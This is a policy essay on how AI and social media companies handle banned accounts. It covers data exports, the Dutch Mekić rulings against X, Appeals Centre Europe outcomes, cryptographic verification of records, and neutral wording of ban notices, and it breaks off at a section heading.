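Large services let users download their data. ChatGPT has an export function, Google has Takeout, and Meta has a download tool for Facebook and Instagram. Users normally start these downloads from inside their account, so a ban can cut off access to the tool. Some banned Meta users complained to the Oversight Board that they couldn't download their content. The Board wants companies to make account histories downloadable.

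Users whose Free, Pro or Max accounts Anthropic has banned can still log in and export their data without contacting the company. The export option is on the same screen as the appeal form, so they can collect evidence before writing the appeal. But Anthropic may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation. Withholding instructions for building a weapon makes sense, but if the restriction also covered a harmless conversation that a classifier had misread, the export would lack the evidence that mattered to the appeal. Anthropic should at least list what it has left out and why.

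Banned users can delete their accounts from the same screen. Someone who does so in anger before appealing may destroy the evidence that the ban was a mistake, so a warning beside the button would help.

Even an unrestricted download mostly contains what the user put into the service, while an appeal is about what the company did in response. A Dutch court drew this distinction in 2024.

### The Mekić rulings

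On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral researcher, shared a news article on X, formerly Twitter, about criticism of EU plans to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and X's software restricted his account. His posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him. X didn't tell him, and he found out because other users couldn't find him. On 16 October X reviewed the restriction, concluded it was a mistake and lifted it, again without telling him.

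Mekić had meanwhile asked X for his data under Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to a copy of their personal data and to information about how an organisation uses it. A month later X referred him to parts of its privacy policy. X did not identify the post that had caused the restriction until January 2024, after he had gone to court.

Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the city's district court, ruled on 4 July 2024 that X had not answered the request properly. X had pointed to its "X Data Archive", which includes a user's posts, likes, received messages and account details. The court found that the archive seemed to cover what the user had done with the account, not what X had done with his data. X had to supply a full and faithful copy of the documents that contained the data, rather than a summary, so that Mekić could check whether X had used it accurately and lawfully.

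The most important part of the ruling for appeals concerns Guano, an internal X system that lists every action taken on an account in chronological order. X therefore already had something close to an appeal record. The court held that this list was Mekić's personal data, so the law entitled him to see it.

The court also treated the restriction as an automated decision that could significantly affect him, because he used the account professionally and a suspected link to child abuse could have had grave consequences. X argued that people had chosen the detection system's settings, but the court replied that no person had taken part in the decision itself. X had to disclose the factors behind the decision in enough detail for him to contest it, but it did not have to disclose the algorithm.

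Some of Mekić's requests failed for lack of evidence. He believed that X had blacklisted him and might have reported him to the US clearing house for child abuse material. X denied both, and the court found no sufficient reason to doubt the denials. X also denied using reputation scores and labels, but Mekić had images of labels on some accounts, and the court ordered disclosure. It is hard to demand a record without some proof that it exists.

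#### The ruling on reasons

Mekić brought a separate small claim under the DSA, which the same court decided a day later (Court of Amsterdam, 2024). It found that hiding an account from searches counts as a restriction of visibility under Article 17, so X should have sent him a statement of reasons. None of X's messages met that article's requirements. X cited the enormous size of its platform, but the court thought that a large platform should make more effort.

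The court found in its reasoning that X had breached Article 17 of the DSA, but it refused to declare the breach formally because Mekić by then knew why X had restricted him. It awarded him $1.87 for breach of contract, the value of the days when he had paid for a service he didn't fully receive, and ordered X to give him an effective point of contact. Two commentaries slightly overstate his victory. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that the court "declared" a violation, and *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) calls the compensation the first damages award under the DSA.

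The court rejected his demand for a statement of reasons on similar grounds, because he had learned what he needed during the lawsuits. The ruling is reasonable in a single case, but it means a platform can withhold its reasons until a user sues and then avoid an order to provide them.

#### The appeal over redactions

In the GDPR case, the district court gave X one month to comply and set a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. X supplied some information in August 2024, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and appealed. Mekić had received only about 10% of the data X held on him, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

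X had blacked out large parts of the Guano notes as trade secrets. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes, assessed X's objections section by section and rejected most of them. X couldn't explain, for example, how showing this user the labels for content unsuitable for work would help anyone get around its systems. The court allowed X to withhold employees' names and to give only the day of each automated action, because bot operators could learn from the exact times how quickly X's defences respond.

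The appeal ruling came on 14 April 2026. Three days later, two members of the Dutch parliament asked the government what the ruling meant for the right of access in the Netherlands and Europe (Kathmann and Dassen, 2026, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). The restriction had lasted five days, but the dispute over the record had taken two and a half years. Few users would go to that trouble, so a button that downloads the record would serve them much better than a right to request it.

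### How far the GDPR reaches

The right of access covers AI assistants as well as social media, because it depends on whether a company handles someone's personal data. The nurse could use it even if the DSA gave her no right to contest a blocked answer. She wouldn't have to explain why she wanted the data. X suggested that Mekić might want material for articles, and the district court found that this wouldn't have made his request an abuse.

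Article 20 of the GDPR (not Article 20 of the DSA, which covers complaints) also gives people a right to data portability. They can receive their data in a structured, machine-readable format and take it to another service. The right covers only data that the person provided and that the company processes automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. It doesn't cover a classifier's label or a reviewer's opinion, because the company produced those.

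| Part of the nurse's record | Portability | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Her question | Yes | Yes |
| The flag on her account | No | Yes |
| The reviewer's reasons | No | Yes, as far as they concern her |
| The factors behind the block | No | Required if the decision was fully automated and serious enough |
| The classifier's version number | No | Uncertain |

The third row follows from an EU judgment, cited by the district court, that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. The fourth row is a problem for the nurse, because one blocked answer is probably not serious enough to give her a right to know the factors behind it. If it isn't, she could learn that the company had flagged her but not why.

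According to the EDPB's 2025 draft guidelines, a user suspended for misuse keeps their GDPR rights, including portability, over data the platform still processes. The platform can't hand over data it has already deleted. Platforms normally have one month to answer an access request, and an appeal may be over by then. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a business may have no right to see the file on its closed account.

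The right of access therefore covers most of the content an export needs but doesn't require a particular layout, and the right to portability requires a suitable format for too little of that content. A company could satisfy both rights with an export designed for appeals, and would then have fewer individual requests to answer.

### Taking the dispute to an outside body

Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a dispute with an online platform to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body's decision isn't binding, and the user can still go to court. Appeals Centre Europe is one of these bodies. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and its procedure has four steps:

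1. The user fills in a free online form.
2. The Centre checks whether it covers the dispute. It excludes hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright and child sexual abuse material.
3. It asks the platform for the content. For a suspended account, this is the last item that supposedly broke the rules.
4. Its staff decide whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour by default.

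Two of the Centre's exclusions would have ruled out Athenia Rodney's case even if she had lived in the EU. Meta banned her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Nearly 5,200 of these concerned Facebook, almost 5,000 Instagram, over 1,700 TikTok and nearly 500 YouTube. By the end of March it had made 10,285 decisions, taking an average of 65 days each. In 7,378 of them, or 72%, the platform had supplied no content and the Centre decided by default. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714, or 59%.

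| Type of dispute | Default decisions | Decisions after review | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed the user's content | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left reported content up | About 1,100 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended the account | Roughly 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

The report doesn't give the number of default decisions for suspended accounts. The figure in the table is the total minus the other two types, and it includes a few disputes about pages and groups.

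The 59% overturn rate is a poor estimate of how often platforms wrongly punish users, because about three-quarters of the reviewed decisions concerned content that a platform had left up. Disputes over alleged hate speech alone made up about half. Three campaign groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases. These groups presumably choose clear violations to report, which raises the rate.

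The relevant figure for people who lost an account is 35%, but the evidence for it is even weaker. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts, or about 2%. The rate of mistakes among the other disputes could be much higher if platforms mostly send the cases they can find easily or expect to win, but it could also be lower.

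#### Why the content doesn't arrive

Platforms sometimes say they can't locate the content, although the user has supplied all the details that Appeals Centre Europe and the platforms agreed were necessary. Sometimes they send something else, such as the user's profile biography. Some claim that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules, which the Centre considers incorrect. YouTube signed a data-sharing agreement and began to send content during the period, but it maintains that comments fall outside the DSA.

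A default decision gives the user a formal win without anyone examining the case. The platform can ignore the decision, and a platform that wouldn't send the evidence has little reason to restore the account. The Centre doesn't consistently hear what happens after its decisions. Some do have an effect. TikTok told the Centre that it had carried out a decision to restore a Romanian user's content and remove the strike, and Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude. But the Centre knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms acted on its more than 1,000 decisions for the three campaign groups.

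Platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the European Commission are working on recommended practices. A platform that loses a dispute by default will still keep the account closed unless withholding content leaves it worse off than sending it would.

#### What a record held by the user would change

If every user had a complete export, the Centre could have reviewed many of the roughly 1,200 default cases about removed content, because the post would be in the user's own file. A decision number would also make it hard for a platform to claim that it couldn't find the case. An export would add little to disputes about content that is still online, since the Centre can already open the user's link.

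Account suspensions are harder to check. According to the Centre, most suspended accounts in eligible disputes had supposedly broken the platform's account policies, not its rules on subjects such as nudity or fraud. If a platform thinks someone has returned after a ban, no single post will settle the matter. The evidence may consist of login histories, payment details and links to other people's accounts. The user can't supply this, and the platform has good reason not to put all of it in a download.

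The export could instead list each item of evidence with a number and a short description, such as "E-4: link to a banned account". The dispute body could then request E-4 and examine it in confidence. If the platform refused, the body would know which item the platform had withheld.

A dispute body also needs a way to tell which file is genuine, because it can't rely on one side's copy alone. A user could replace a threat with a harmless joke before sending the export, or the platform could produce a different version and accuse an honest user of forgery.

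### How an outsider can check the file

If the nurse gives her export to a reviewer at a dispute body, four tools in common use elsewhere could help the reviewer check it.

The company first calculates a hash of the file. A hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same code. If someone changes "overturned" to "upheld", the code will be completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to create another file with the original code. The reviewer can recalculate the hash and compare it with the company's.

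A forger could alter the file and calculate a new hash, so the company also signs the hash with its secret key. Anyone can check this digital signature with the matching public key. The reviewer should get the public key from the company's website, not from the nurse, because a forger could supply a false key along with a false file. If the check succeeds, someone with the company's secret key signed this exact file.

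The company could still rewrite the record after the appeal and sign it with an earlier date. A trusted timestamp prevents this. An independent service receives the hash, adds the current time and signs both. The service never receives the nurse's question. If the company gets a timestamp on the day of the block, it can't later invent a different reason and get a timestamp for that day.

But it could prepare two versions on the same day, with different reasons, and produce whichever proved more convenient. This is where an append-only log helps. The company enters the hash of each record in a list that it can add to but can't change without detection. In a simple version, each log value depends on all the records before it:

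*L*₁ = hash(*R*₁)

*L*₂ = hash(*L*₁, *R*₂)

*L*₃ = hash(*L*₂, *R*₃)

Here *R*₁ is the hash of the first record, and so on. If the company publishes *L*₃ and later alters the first record, *R*₁ changes, and so do *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃. The new *L*₃ no longer matches the published one. If the log allows only one opening entry for each decision number, the company has to commit to one version from the start. It can add the appeal and the outcome as later entries.

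Checking one record this way would mean recalculating everything that came after it. Practical logs arrange the hashes in a tree instead, so a reviewer needs only about 20 of them to confirm that a record is in a log of a million records. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this type to detect wrongly issued website security certificates. Independent organisations should keep copies of the published values, because otherwise the company could show different logs to different people.

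| Tool | If the check succeeds | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the code | Someone may have replaced both |
| Signature | The company's key signed this file | The company may have written it later than it claims |
| Timestamp | The file existed by the stated time | The company may have prepared other versions |
| Append-only log | The company has kept this entry unchanged | The entry may be false, or others may be missing |

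#### False and missing records

A record with a false reason would pass all four checks. If the company wrote that a trained reviewer had read the nurse's case when software had decided it, the signature would only prove that the company had made the claim. That is still useful, because the company can't deny having made it if an employee later contradicts it. The checks also don't show whether the block was right, which someone has to judge by reading the question and the rule.

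Missing records are harder to detect than altered ones. If the company gives the nurse a signed receipt with the notice, she can prove that an entry should exist. Mekić received no notice, so he would have had no receipt and no reason to look for one. A company that hides a restriction from the user can also leave it out of the log.

An auditor could look for gaps in the log by sending requests that the filter is known to block and checking whether each block appears. If the company left out 1% of blocks at random, a test with 300 blocks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. The test works only if the company can't recognise the auditor's accounts, and it wouldn't find omissions confined to a few users.

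Existing standards for signatures, timestamps and logs don't specify what a record of an AI refusal should contain. OpenAI and Anthropic could both sign their exports correctly and still use different names for the same kind of block. The DSA Transparency Database's format would be a reasonable starting point for common fields, but someone would need to fill its gaps first.

#### Checking what the company has withheld

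A company can also replace a withheld entry in the export with the entry's hash. If a court later sees the original, it can use the hash to confirm that the company hasn't changed the entry since the export. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read X's full notes, and a hash from October 2023 would have let it check that they hadn't changed since then.

Short entries need extra protection. A day has only 86,400 seconds, so if X replaced the exact time of an action with a plain hash, a program could hash every second of the day and find the match almost instantly. X can prevent this by adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it, and revealing that number only to the court.

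### The risks of handing over the record

Some material can't go back to the user. Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime, and a company shouldn't return instructions for making a nerve agent. In these cases, the export should include a description of the item, the rule applied, and a reference number that an authorised reviewer can use to find the original. People falsely accused of posting child exploitation material may therefore receive the least evidence, even though they face the most serious accusation.

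A hash of the flagged file might help users identify it. A father whose innocent bath-time photograph triggered the software could hash the pictures on his phone and find the one that matched. But an offender could do the same to learn which of his files the company can detect. The company could instead give the hash to the user's lawyer or a dispute body, though giving it to a dispute body doesn't help while these bodies exclude such cases, as Appeals Centre Europe does.

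Other people's data needs similar care, since the nurse might send the export to a journalist without thinking about her patient. If the company hashes and signs each part of the record separately, a version without the patient's details can still pass the checks. The export should protect people who report a user as carefully as the notice does. The EDPB's draft advises platforms to define in advance when they need to reveal the identity of someone who reports a user, and to tell that person it can happen.

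An export also creates something that others can demand. An employer might ask job applicants for proof that no AI company has ever flagged them, or a violent partner might insist on seeing the file. A signature makes this worse, because the user can't claim that the file is fake. Companies can reduce the danger by creating the export only when the user asks, and by letting her prove the outcome of an appeal without revealing the conversation. Neither measure will protect someone whose partner is standing beside her, so the export should contain only what the case requires.

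A thief who controls an account might request the export to read the owner's conversations. A company should therefore check the requester's identity again before it releases the file, without relying on a password or phone number the thief may have changed.

The platform also has to decide how long to keep the material. The GDPR requires it to delete personal data it no longer needs, but Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about removals and suspensions from the previous six months and can take up to three months to resolve them. A platform that deleted the content after six months could lose the evidence during a dispute. Nine months would be a safer minimum, with a longer period if the case goes to court.

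A user who complains to the platform in the sixth month, as the DSA allows, and waits for an answer may then miss the Centre's deadline. A signed export doesn't extend that deadline, but it lets the company delete its own copy sooner. The user can keep the file as long as she likes, and the company can still confirm years later that it is genuine. The log needs to keep only the hash, which reveals practically nothing about the nurse or her patient if the company added a random number and has deleted that too.

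## Recording a decision without judging the user

A careless word about the user in a signed export can do harm for years after the decision. In an unverified forum post about the job applicants' CVs, tanwe reports that OpenAI closed the recruiter's account for "Cyber Abuse". That label could mean that software flagged the CVs, that the CVs broke a rule, that the recruiter wanted to attack somebody's computer, or that the recruiter is a criminal. A company usually has good evidence for only the first two claims.

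| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | A classifier flagged four messages, and the company closed the account | The company's logs |
| Whether the content broke a rule | The messages asked for help with an attack, which section 2 forbids | The messages and the rule |
| What the user intended | The user wanted to break into a firm's network | A stated purpose, other conduct, facts from outside the service |
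| What kind of person the user is | The user is a malicious actor | A long history, most of it outside the service |

### What accountability requires

An appeal can show that software misread the content or that staff misapplied the rule. An outsider can check for either error by comparing the logs, the content and the text of the rule, without knowing what the user intended.

Intent is hard to infer from a violation. Facebook's data scientists examined a small sample of users flagged for sharing inappropriate images of children and found that more than 75% "did not exhibit malicious intent", according to the NZ Herald. Some were teenagers in a relationship who had sent each other pictures of themselves, and others had shared a crude meme because they found it funny. If that sample is representative, a company that recorded malice for every confirmed violation of this kind would be wrong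 about most of the users, even if it classified every image correctly.

A claim about intent also changes what the user has to prove. The recruiter offered to send job postings, recruitment records and the original prompts to OpenAI. The prompts alone should show whether anyone asked for help with an attack, and OpenAI presumably had them already. The other documents matter mainly if the recruiter has to prove an innocent purpose, which is much harder than showing what the prompts asked for.

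Claims about a user's character do the most damage because they aren't confined to one message. A finding that a message broke section 2 concerns only that message, but "malicious actor" in an account's file could influence how a reviewer reads every later message, including ambiguous ones.

### Google and the father's photographs

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track an infection, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cleared up the infection. The father's phone had automatically copied the photographs to Google's servers, and Google disabled his account two days after he took them. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) reports the case, identifying him only as Mark.

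| Who | What they examined | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Google's classifier | The uploaded photographs | They resembled child sexual abuse material |
| Google's reviewers | The photographs and other material in the account | The photographs broke Google's rules, and an older video was also problematic |
| San Francisco police | Everything Google held on Mark | "No crime occurred" |

The older video showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember it, but thought it was probably a private moment with his wife and son.

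Google told Mark that the account contained "harmful content" that might be illegal, and linked to a list of possible reasons. He guessed the right one and explained the infection in his appeal. Google rejected the appeal a few days later without giving a reason. Mark didn't know about the video, so he couldn't have defended it.

Mark lost more than ten years of emails, contacts and photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google ran his mobile plan. The police investigator then couldn't reach him by phone or email. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021, after the investigator had closed the case. He asked the investigator to tell Google that he was innocent, but by Mark's account, the investigator said only Google could help. He sent Google the police report with a second appeal, which also failed.

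Cassio, a father in Houston, had almost the same experience. A detective quickly cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician, but Google kept his account closed. Neither father recovered his account, though one retrieved some data from what Google had given the police, according to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*.

#### Did Google and the police disagree?

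The EFF describes Google's AI as "mistaken", while the reporter, who saw Mark's photographs, found the decision to flag them understandable. Both views are reasonable. The classifier detected explicit images of a child, as Google designed it to, but it couldn't determine why Mark had taken them. The more serious failure came afterwards, when Google had Mark's explanation and, later, the police report.

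Whether the police contradicted Google depends on what Google had found. Its reviewers are supposed to check flagged images against the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. If they decided that Mark's photographs met it, the police report was strong evidence that they were wrong. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor, agreed with the police that medical images don't qualify. But if Google had applied a stricter policy of its own, the police report didn't show whether Google was wrong, and Mark needed to know whether that policy had an exception for medical photographs.

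Google's head of child safety operations, Claire Lilley, later told the newspaper that the reviewers hadn't detected a rash or redness. This suggests a medical purpose could have affected their decision. If Google had recorded "no rash or redness visible" and shown Mark the record, he could have replied with the doctor's diagnosis, which is much better evidence of an infection than the colour of the skin in a photograph.

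Google has since begun telling suspended users more about why they were suspended. But according to Google's *Your account is disabled*, the company still limits the number of appeals for some violations and may refuse data downloads in cases of child sexual abuse material. A parent in Mark's position today might therefore know the accusation but still lose the family's photographs.

### Rewriting an accusing notice

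Suppose the recruiter had received this invented notice:

> We have banned you for attempting to use our service for cyber abuse. You repeatedly tried to get around our safeguards. We do not tolerate malicious users.

A neutral version could read:

> On 3 June our software flagged four messages from your account as requests for help with a cyberattack (cyber abuse policy, section 2, version 5). Two of them reworded an earlier message that we had already blocked. A reviewer read all four, including the attached CVs, and decided they broke section 2. We closed the account on 4 June. We have made no finding about who sent the messages or why. You can appeal here.

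| Accusing notice | Facts that survive | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| "attempting to use our service for cyber abuse" | Four messages, their date, the rule and the reviewer's finding | The claim about purpose |
| "repeatedly tried to get around our safeguards" | Two messages reworded after a block | The motive for rewording them |
| "malicious users" | None | The claim about character |

The neutral notice is longer because it contains more facts. The recruiter can now see that the CVs were involved and that rewording counted against the account, and can reply that OpenAI itself advises people to rephrase after a wrong flag. The company's position is unchanged, since the account is still closed and the notice still includes the finding that the messages broke section 2.

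### Repeat offenders, intent and threats

A company has to recognise people who keep breaking its rules, and OpenAI considers "past or repeat violations" when it chooses a penalty. A company can do this by counting confirmed violations instead of labelling the user. An entry that reads "three confirmed breaches of the spam rule in 60 days" is as useful for enforcement as "known spammer", and the user can dispute each breach. If one appeal succeeds, the count drops to two, while a label might stay in place because nobody remembers what it was based on.

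Article 23 of the DSA works similarly. The text that Prighter reproduces requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content", after a warning and for a reasonable period. The test is mainly what someone posted and how often. The article also lists the user's intention as a factor, but only where the platform can identify it.

Some rules require a judgment about intent. A seller who takes payment for 30 phones and delivers none may be a fraudster or may have lost the stock in a fire. If the company decides it was fraud, the record has to include that finding, because leaving it out would hide the reason for the ban. The record should also include the evidence, such as a message to a friend about keeping the money, and limit the finding to those 30 sales. The seller can then dispute the finding with a fire report.

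More often, the user states the purpose and the company only needs to quote it. A record such as "The message asks how to make a knife in order to kill a relative" remains true even if the user was joking.

A threat may need to be referred to the police, but the reviewer's prediction of what the user will do belongs in the safety file, with the messages that support it. If the company copies "dangerous person" into the appeal record, an appeal reviewer may uphold a spam ban because she is afraid of the user.

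The police also need the facts more than the company's opinion of the user. OpenAI's general page *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* refers to stopping "bad actors". That phrase fairly describes people who try to produce abuse images, but it would be a serious accusation in a report about a father with a medical photograph. Mark's case shows that information should also go back to the company. A referral file needs a place for the outcome, and a finding that no crime occurred should automatically reopen the company's decision.

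### The toxicologist and the poisoner

Suppose a toxicologist and a poisoner ask an assistant, in the same words, which plant toxins are hardest to detect after death. The toxicologist wants to improve her laboratory's tests, and the poisoner wants to avoid getting caught. A classifier blocks both questions.

If a toxicologist and a poisoner make the same request, and the company has the same information about both, its two records should be identical. It may be right to block them both if the answer would make a murder easier to hide. But if the company recorded "attempted to conceal a poisoning", it would be wrong about the toxicologist and right about the poisoner only by luck.

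Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, includes a useful exercise for such cases. Claude imagines 1,000 different people sending the same message and chooses the best response to all of them. One example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are curious or worried about safety, the information is easy to find, and assuming malice would insult them, so Claude can probably answer. A request for step-by-step instructions for making the gas deserves more caution.

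Under the constitution, some tasks may also be so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. A reviewer can infer almost nothing about the user from such a refusal. If two of 1,000 people who asked about toxins were planning a murder, the record "Asked which toxins are hard to detect; blocked under section 4" would be true for all of them, while a record of murderous intent would be false for 998.

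#### When the users say more

Once the two users' messages differ, their records can too. If the poisoner adds that her husband's doctor mustn't notice anything, the company should quote that sentence in the record and may need to consider a referral. If the toxicologist says where she works, the record should note this and whether anyone has checked it. The poisoner could also claim to be a toxicologist. According to the constitution, people who give false context to get help take on at least part of the responsibility for the harm, and a record of what they claimed would be evidence of that.

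Anthropic allows Claude to act on suspicion within a conversation. Claude should normally explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who says they want to kill their sister with it, and it may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if the user says they were joking. That is reasonable within a single conversation, but an account flag can last for years and affect unrelated requests, so it needs better evidence than a remark that may have been a joke.

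#### What developers tell models about refusing

The constitution warns Claude against unnecessarily assuming or citing bad intent, and against lecturing people who haven't asked for moral guidance. When a request is almost always harmless but occasionally dangerous, Claude can decline in a "clearly non-judgmental" way and acknowledge that this user probably means no harm. It doesn't have to explain why, but it should make clear that it isn't helping rather than quietly give a worse answer. The toxicologist would then know that Claude had refused, but might not know which rule to dispute.

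The first version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, came out in 2024 and included the default "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" (thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). OpenAI later added an explicit commitment to intellectual freedom, so that models would help people explore controversial subjects while still refusing to give detailed instructions for making a bomb (OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*).

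OpenAI rewrote the document again in October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the new version has five central values, including harm minimisation, human agency and care, and omits most of the earlier detailed guidance on style. The release notes don't mention the old default about intentions. With less guidance on style, the tone of refusals depends more on the model's judgment, so OpenAI would have to sample real refusals to check it.

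These documents describe what the companies want from their models, but a model may still refuse in an accusing tone. They also don't apply to the staff and software that write ban notices. It would be odd for Anthropic to train Claude not to presume bad intent and then presume it in an email about the same conversation.

### When someone else used the account

When a company writes "You uploaded prohibited material", it is claiming that the user did it. The company may not know this, because its logs show which account, device or API key (the secret code that lets a customer's software use a model) was used.

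In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a post on OpenAI's forum, alabunskiy says their company used its account only for three small demonstrations on its website, and suspects that someone stole a key and misused it. According to the post, OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard reply and didn't say what it had found. These claims are unverified, and alabunskiy offers no proof of a theft.

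The dispute would be easier to resolve if OpenAI had written "requests made with the key ending 7Q2 between 02.10 and 02.40". The customer could then check whether its website used that key and who else had access to it. If a thief sent the requests, the record of the violation could still be correct, but OpenAI should attach it to the stolen key and remove it from the owner's history. An offender could falsely claim that the key was stolen, so until OpenAI has compared the login and key histories, it should note in the record that it hasn't established who sent the requests.

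The same question arises when an account is shared rather than stolen. Jennifer Watkins, a medical worker in Australia, let her seven-year-old twins use a tablet logged into her Google account. One of them filmed his bottom after a classmate's dare and uploaded the video to YouTube. Software flagged it within minutes, an employee confirmed the violation, and Watkins lost access to her email, documents and photographs.

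She explained in her first appeal that her sons had uploaded the video. Google's agents replied that the video broke the rules even if uploading it was a child's oblivious act, and kept rejecting her appeals for more than a month. A day after a reporter asked about the case, Google restored the account and acknowledged that the upload wasn't malicious.

The agents may well have been right about the video. Dave Willner, a former trust and safety worker at several technology companies, told the newspaper that paedophiles collect and share images that parents took innocently. That is a good reason to remove the video, but not to close the mother's email account. A record with separate entries for the content and the account holder's part in it would have let the agents uphold the removal and lift the ban.

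Another mother, in Colorado, didn't know which video was at issue. It took her weeks to discover that her nine-year-old son had used her old phone to upload a clip of himself dancing naked, according to extracts in mjtsai's *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023). Google restored her account after four months, again after a newspaper had asked, and didn't tell her. If the notice had included the upload time and the phone's name, she could have questioned her son the same day.

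In disputes over Meta's wrongful bans, one parent reported losing both her Instagram account and another she had linked to it to protect her teenage son (ABC7 News' *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored*).

### What happens to flags after an appeal

A successful appeal should clear the flag as well as lift the penalty. For profiles on Google Search, Google's *How to appeal content violations* says that if a specialist finds no violation, the company can restore the content or access and remove "any associated violations". OpenAI promises to reverse the enforcement action after a successful appeal, but its transparency page doesn't mention the flags that led to it.

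When the company erases a flag, it should also undo whatever depended on it. If a user received a 30-day suspension for her third violation and then wins an appeal against the first, the company should recalculate the suspension as though she had only two violations. It can keep an anonymous copy of the case to count its errors and retrain the classifier.

Copies outside the company are harder to correct. The clearing house that received Google's reports adds new abuse images to a database of digital fingerprints, which it shares with other companies. After learning this, Mark's wife deleted the photographs from her iPhone, fearing that Apple would flag her too. A company that reverses such a decision should therefore tell everyone it reported the user to.

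Even if the appeal fails, the flag should eventually expire. Suppose a platform bans anyone with three confirmed violations, and a user breaks a rule in January 2024, March 2025 and June 2026. Without expiry, the third violation gets her banned. If violations expire after 12 months, she never has more than one on record, while a spammer who breaks the rules three times in a week is still banned. Someone could exploit this by breaking the rules twice a year indefinitely, so the most serious violations should last longer, and a few may need to be permanent. Flags that nobody has reviewed should expire soonest, because far more of them are likely to be wrong.

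YouTube distinguishes between correcting a mistake and giving someone another chance. A creator who wins an appeal against a ban gets the old channel back with its videos and subscribers. *YouTube prepares to welcome back banned creators with "second chance" program* explains that creators who return through that programme have to start a new channel and rebuild their audience. A company should likewise treat a user whose flag is overturned as if the violation never happened. If the flag has only expired, the company can keep the history but should stop counting it.

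#### No penalty for appealing

An appeal should never count against the person who files it, even if it fails. Most people whose appeals fail have only disagreed with a decision. In the AppealMod experiment, Reddit moderators rejected or ignored about 89% of ordinary appeals, so a rule that treated every failed appeal as misuse would punish almost everyone who appealed.

Article 23 requires platforms to stop processing complaints from people who "frequently submit" manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms must warn the person first, and the suspension lasts for a reasonable period. The article doesn't require them to close the person's account.

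OpenAI's warning is much looser than Article 23. OpenAI warns that misuse of the complaints process, "such as submitting manifestly unfounded notices", may "result in action". It doesn't require the misuse to be frequent, promise a warning first or say what the action might be. "Notices" may refer mainly to reports about other people's content, but the warning appears directly below the instructions for appeals. OpenAI could adopt the conditions in Article 23 and state that a failed appeal made in good faith has no consequences.

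### Whether respectful treatment changes anything

Neutral records are worth keeping because they are more accurate, but companies may also hope that users who feel fairly treated will accept decisions and follow the rules. Research on appeals gives only limited support for that hope. In the 2020 study by Vaccaro and colleagues, none of the appeal designs made people see the system as fairer. Atreja and colleagues criticise that study because its participants responded to hypothetical cases and received an unfavourable outcome whatever they wrote. A polite explanation may not make a system seem fairer to people whose appeals always fail.

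Atreja and colleagues also cite evidence that the outcome of a decision affects how satisfied people are with the process. This makes satisfaction surveys hard to interpret. If a company introduced respectful notices and granted more appeals in the same month, it couldn't tell which change had pleased its users unless it compared people who had received the same outcome.

When participants in the 2020 study could explain themselves, they defended their behaviour, added context or questioned the policy. The Reddit moderators looked for signs that banned users had reflected on their behaviour. This puts people who broke no rule at a disadvantage, as the AppealMod form also did.

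A company could test accusing notices against neutral ones the same way it would test detailed notices against general ones, by sending each kind to a random half of penalised users. It would then compare how many users in each group appealed, how many appeals succeeded and how many users broke a rule again within 90 days. Reviewers would have to judge the later violations without knowing which notice each user had received. If the neutral group broke the rules more often, that would be a drawback of neutral wording, but the company could try a clearer warning about the next penalty before returning to notices that call users malicious.

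## What appeal figures reveal about the system

Anthropic (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. Reversals were about 11% of appeals and about 0.4% of bans. Neither percentage reliably measures how often the company bans people by mistake, because most banned users never appealed and reviewers can misjudge the appeals they receive.

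### Three rates

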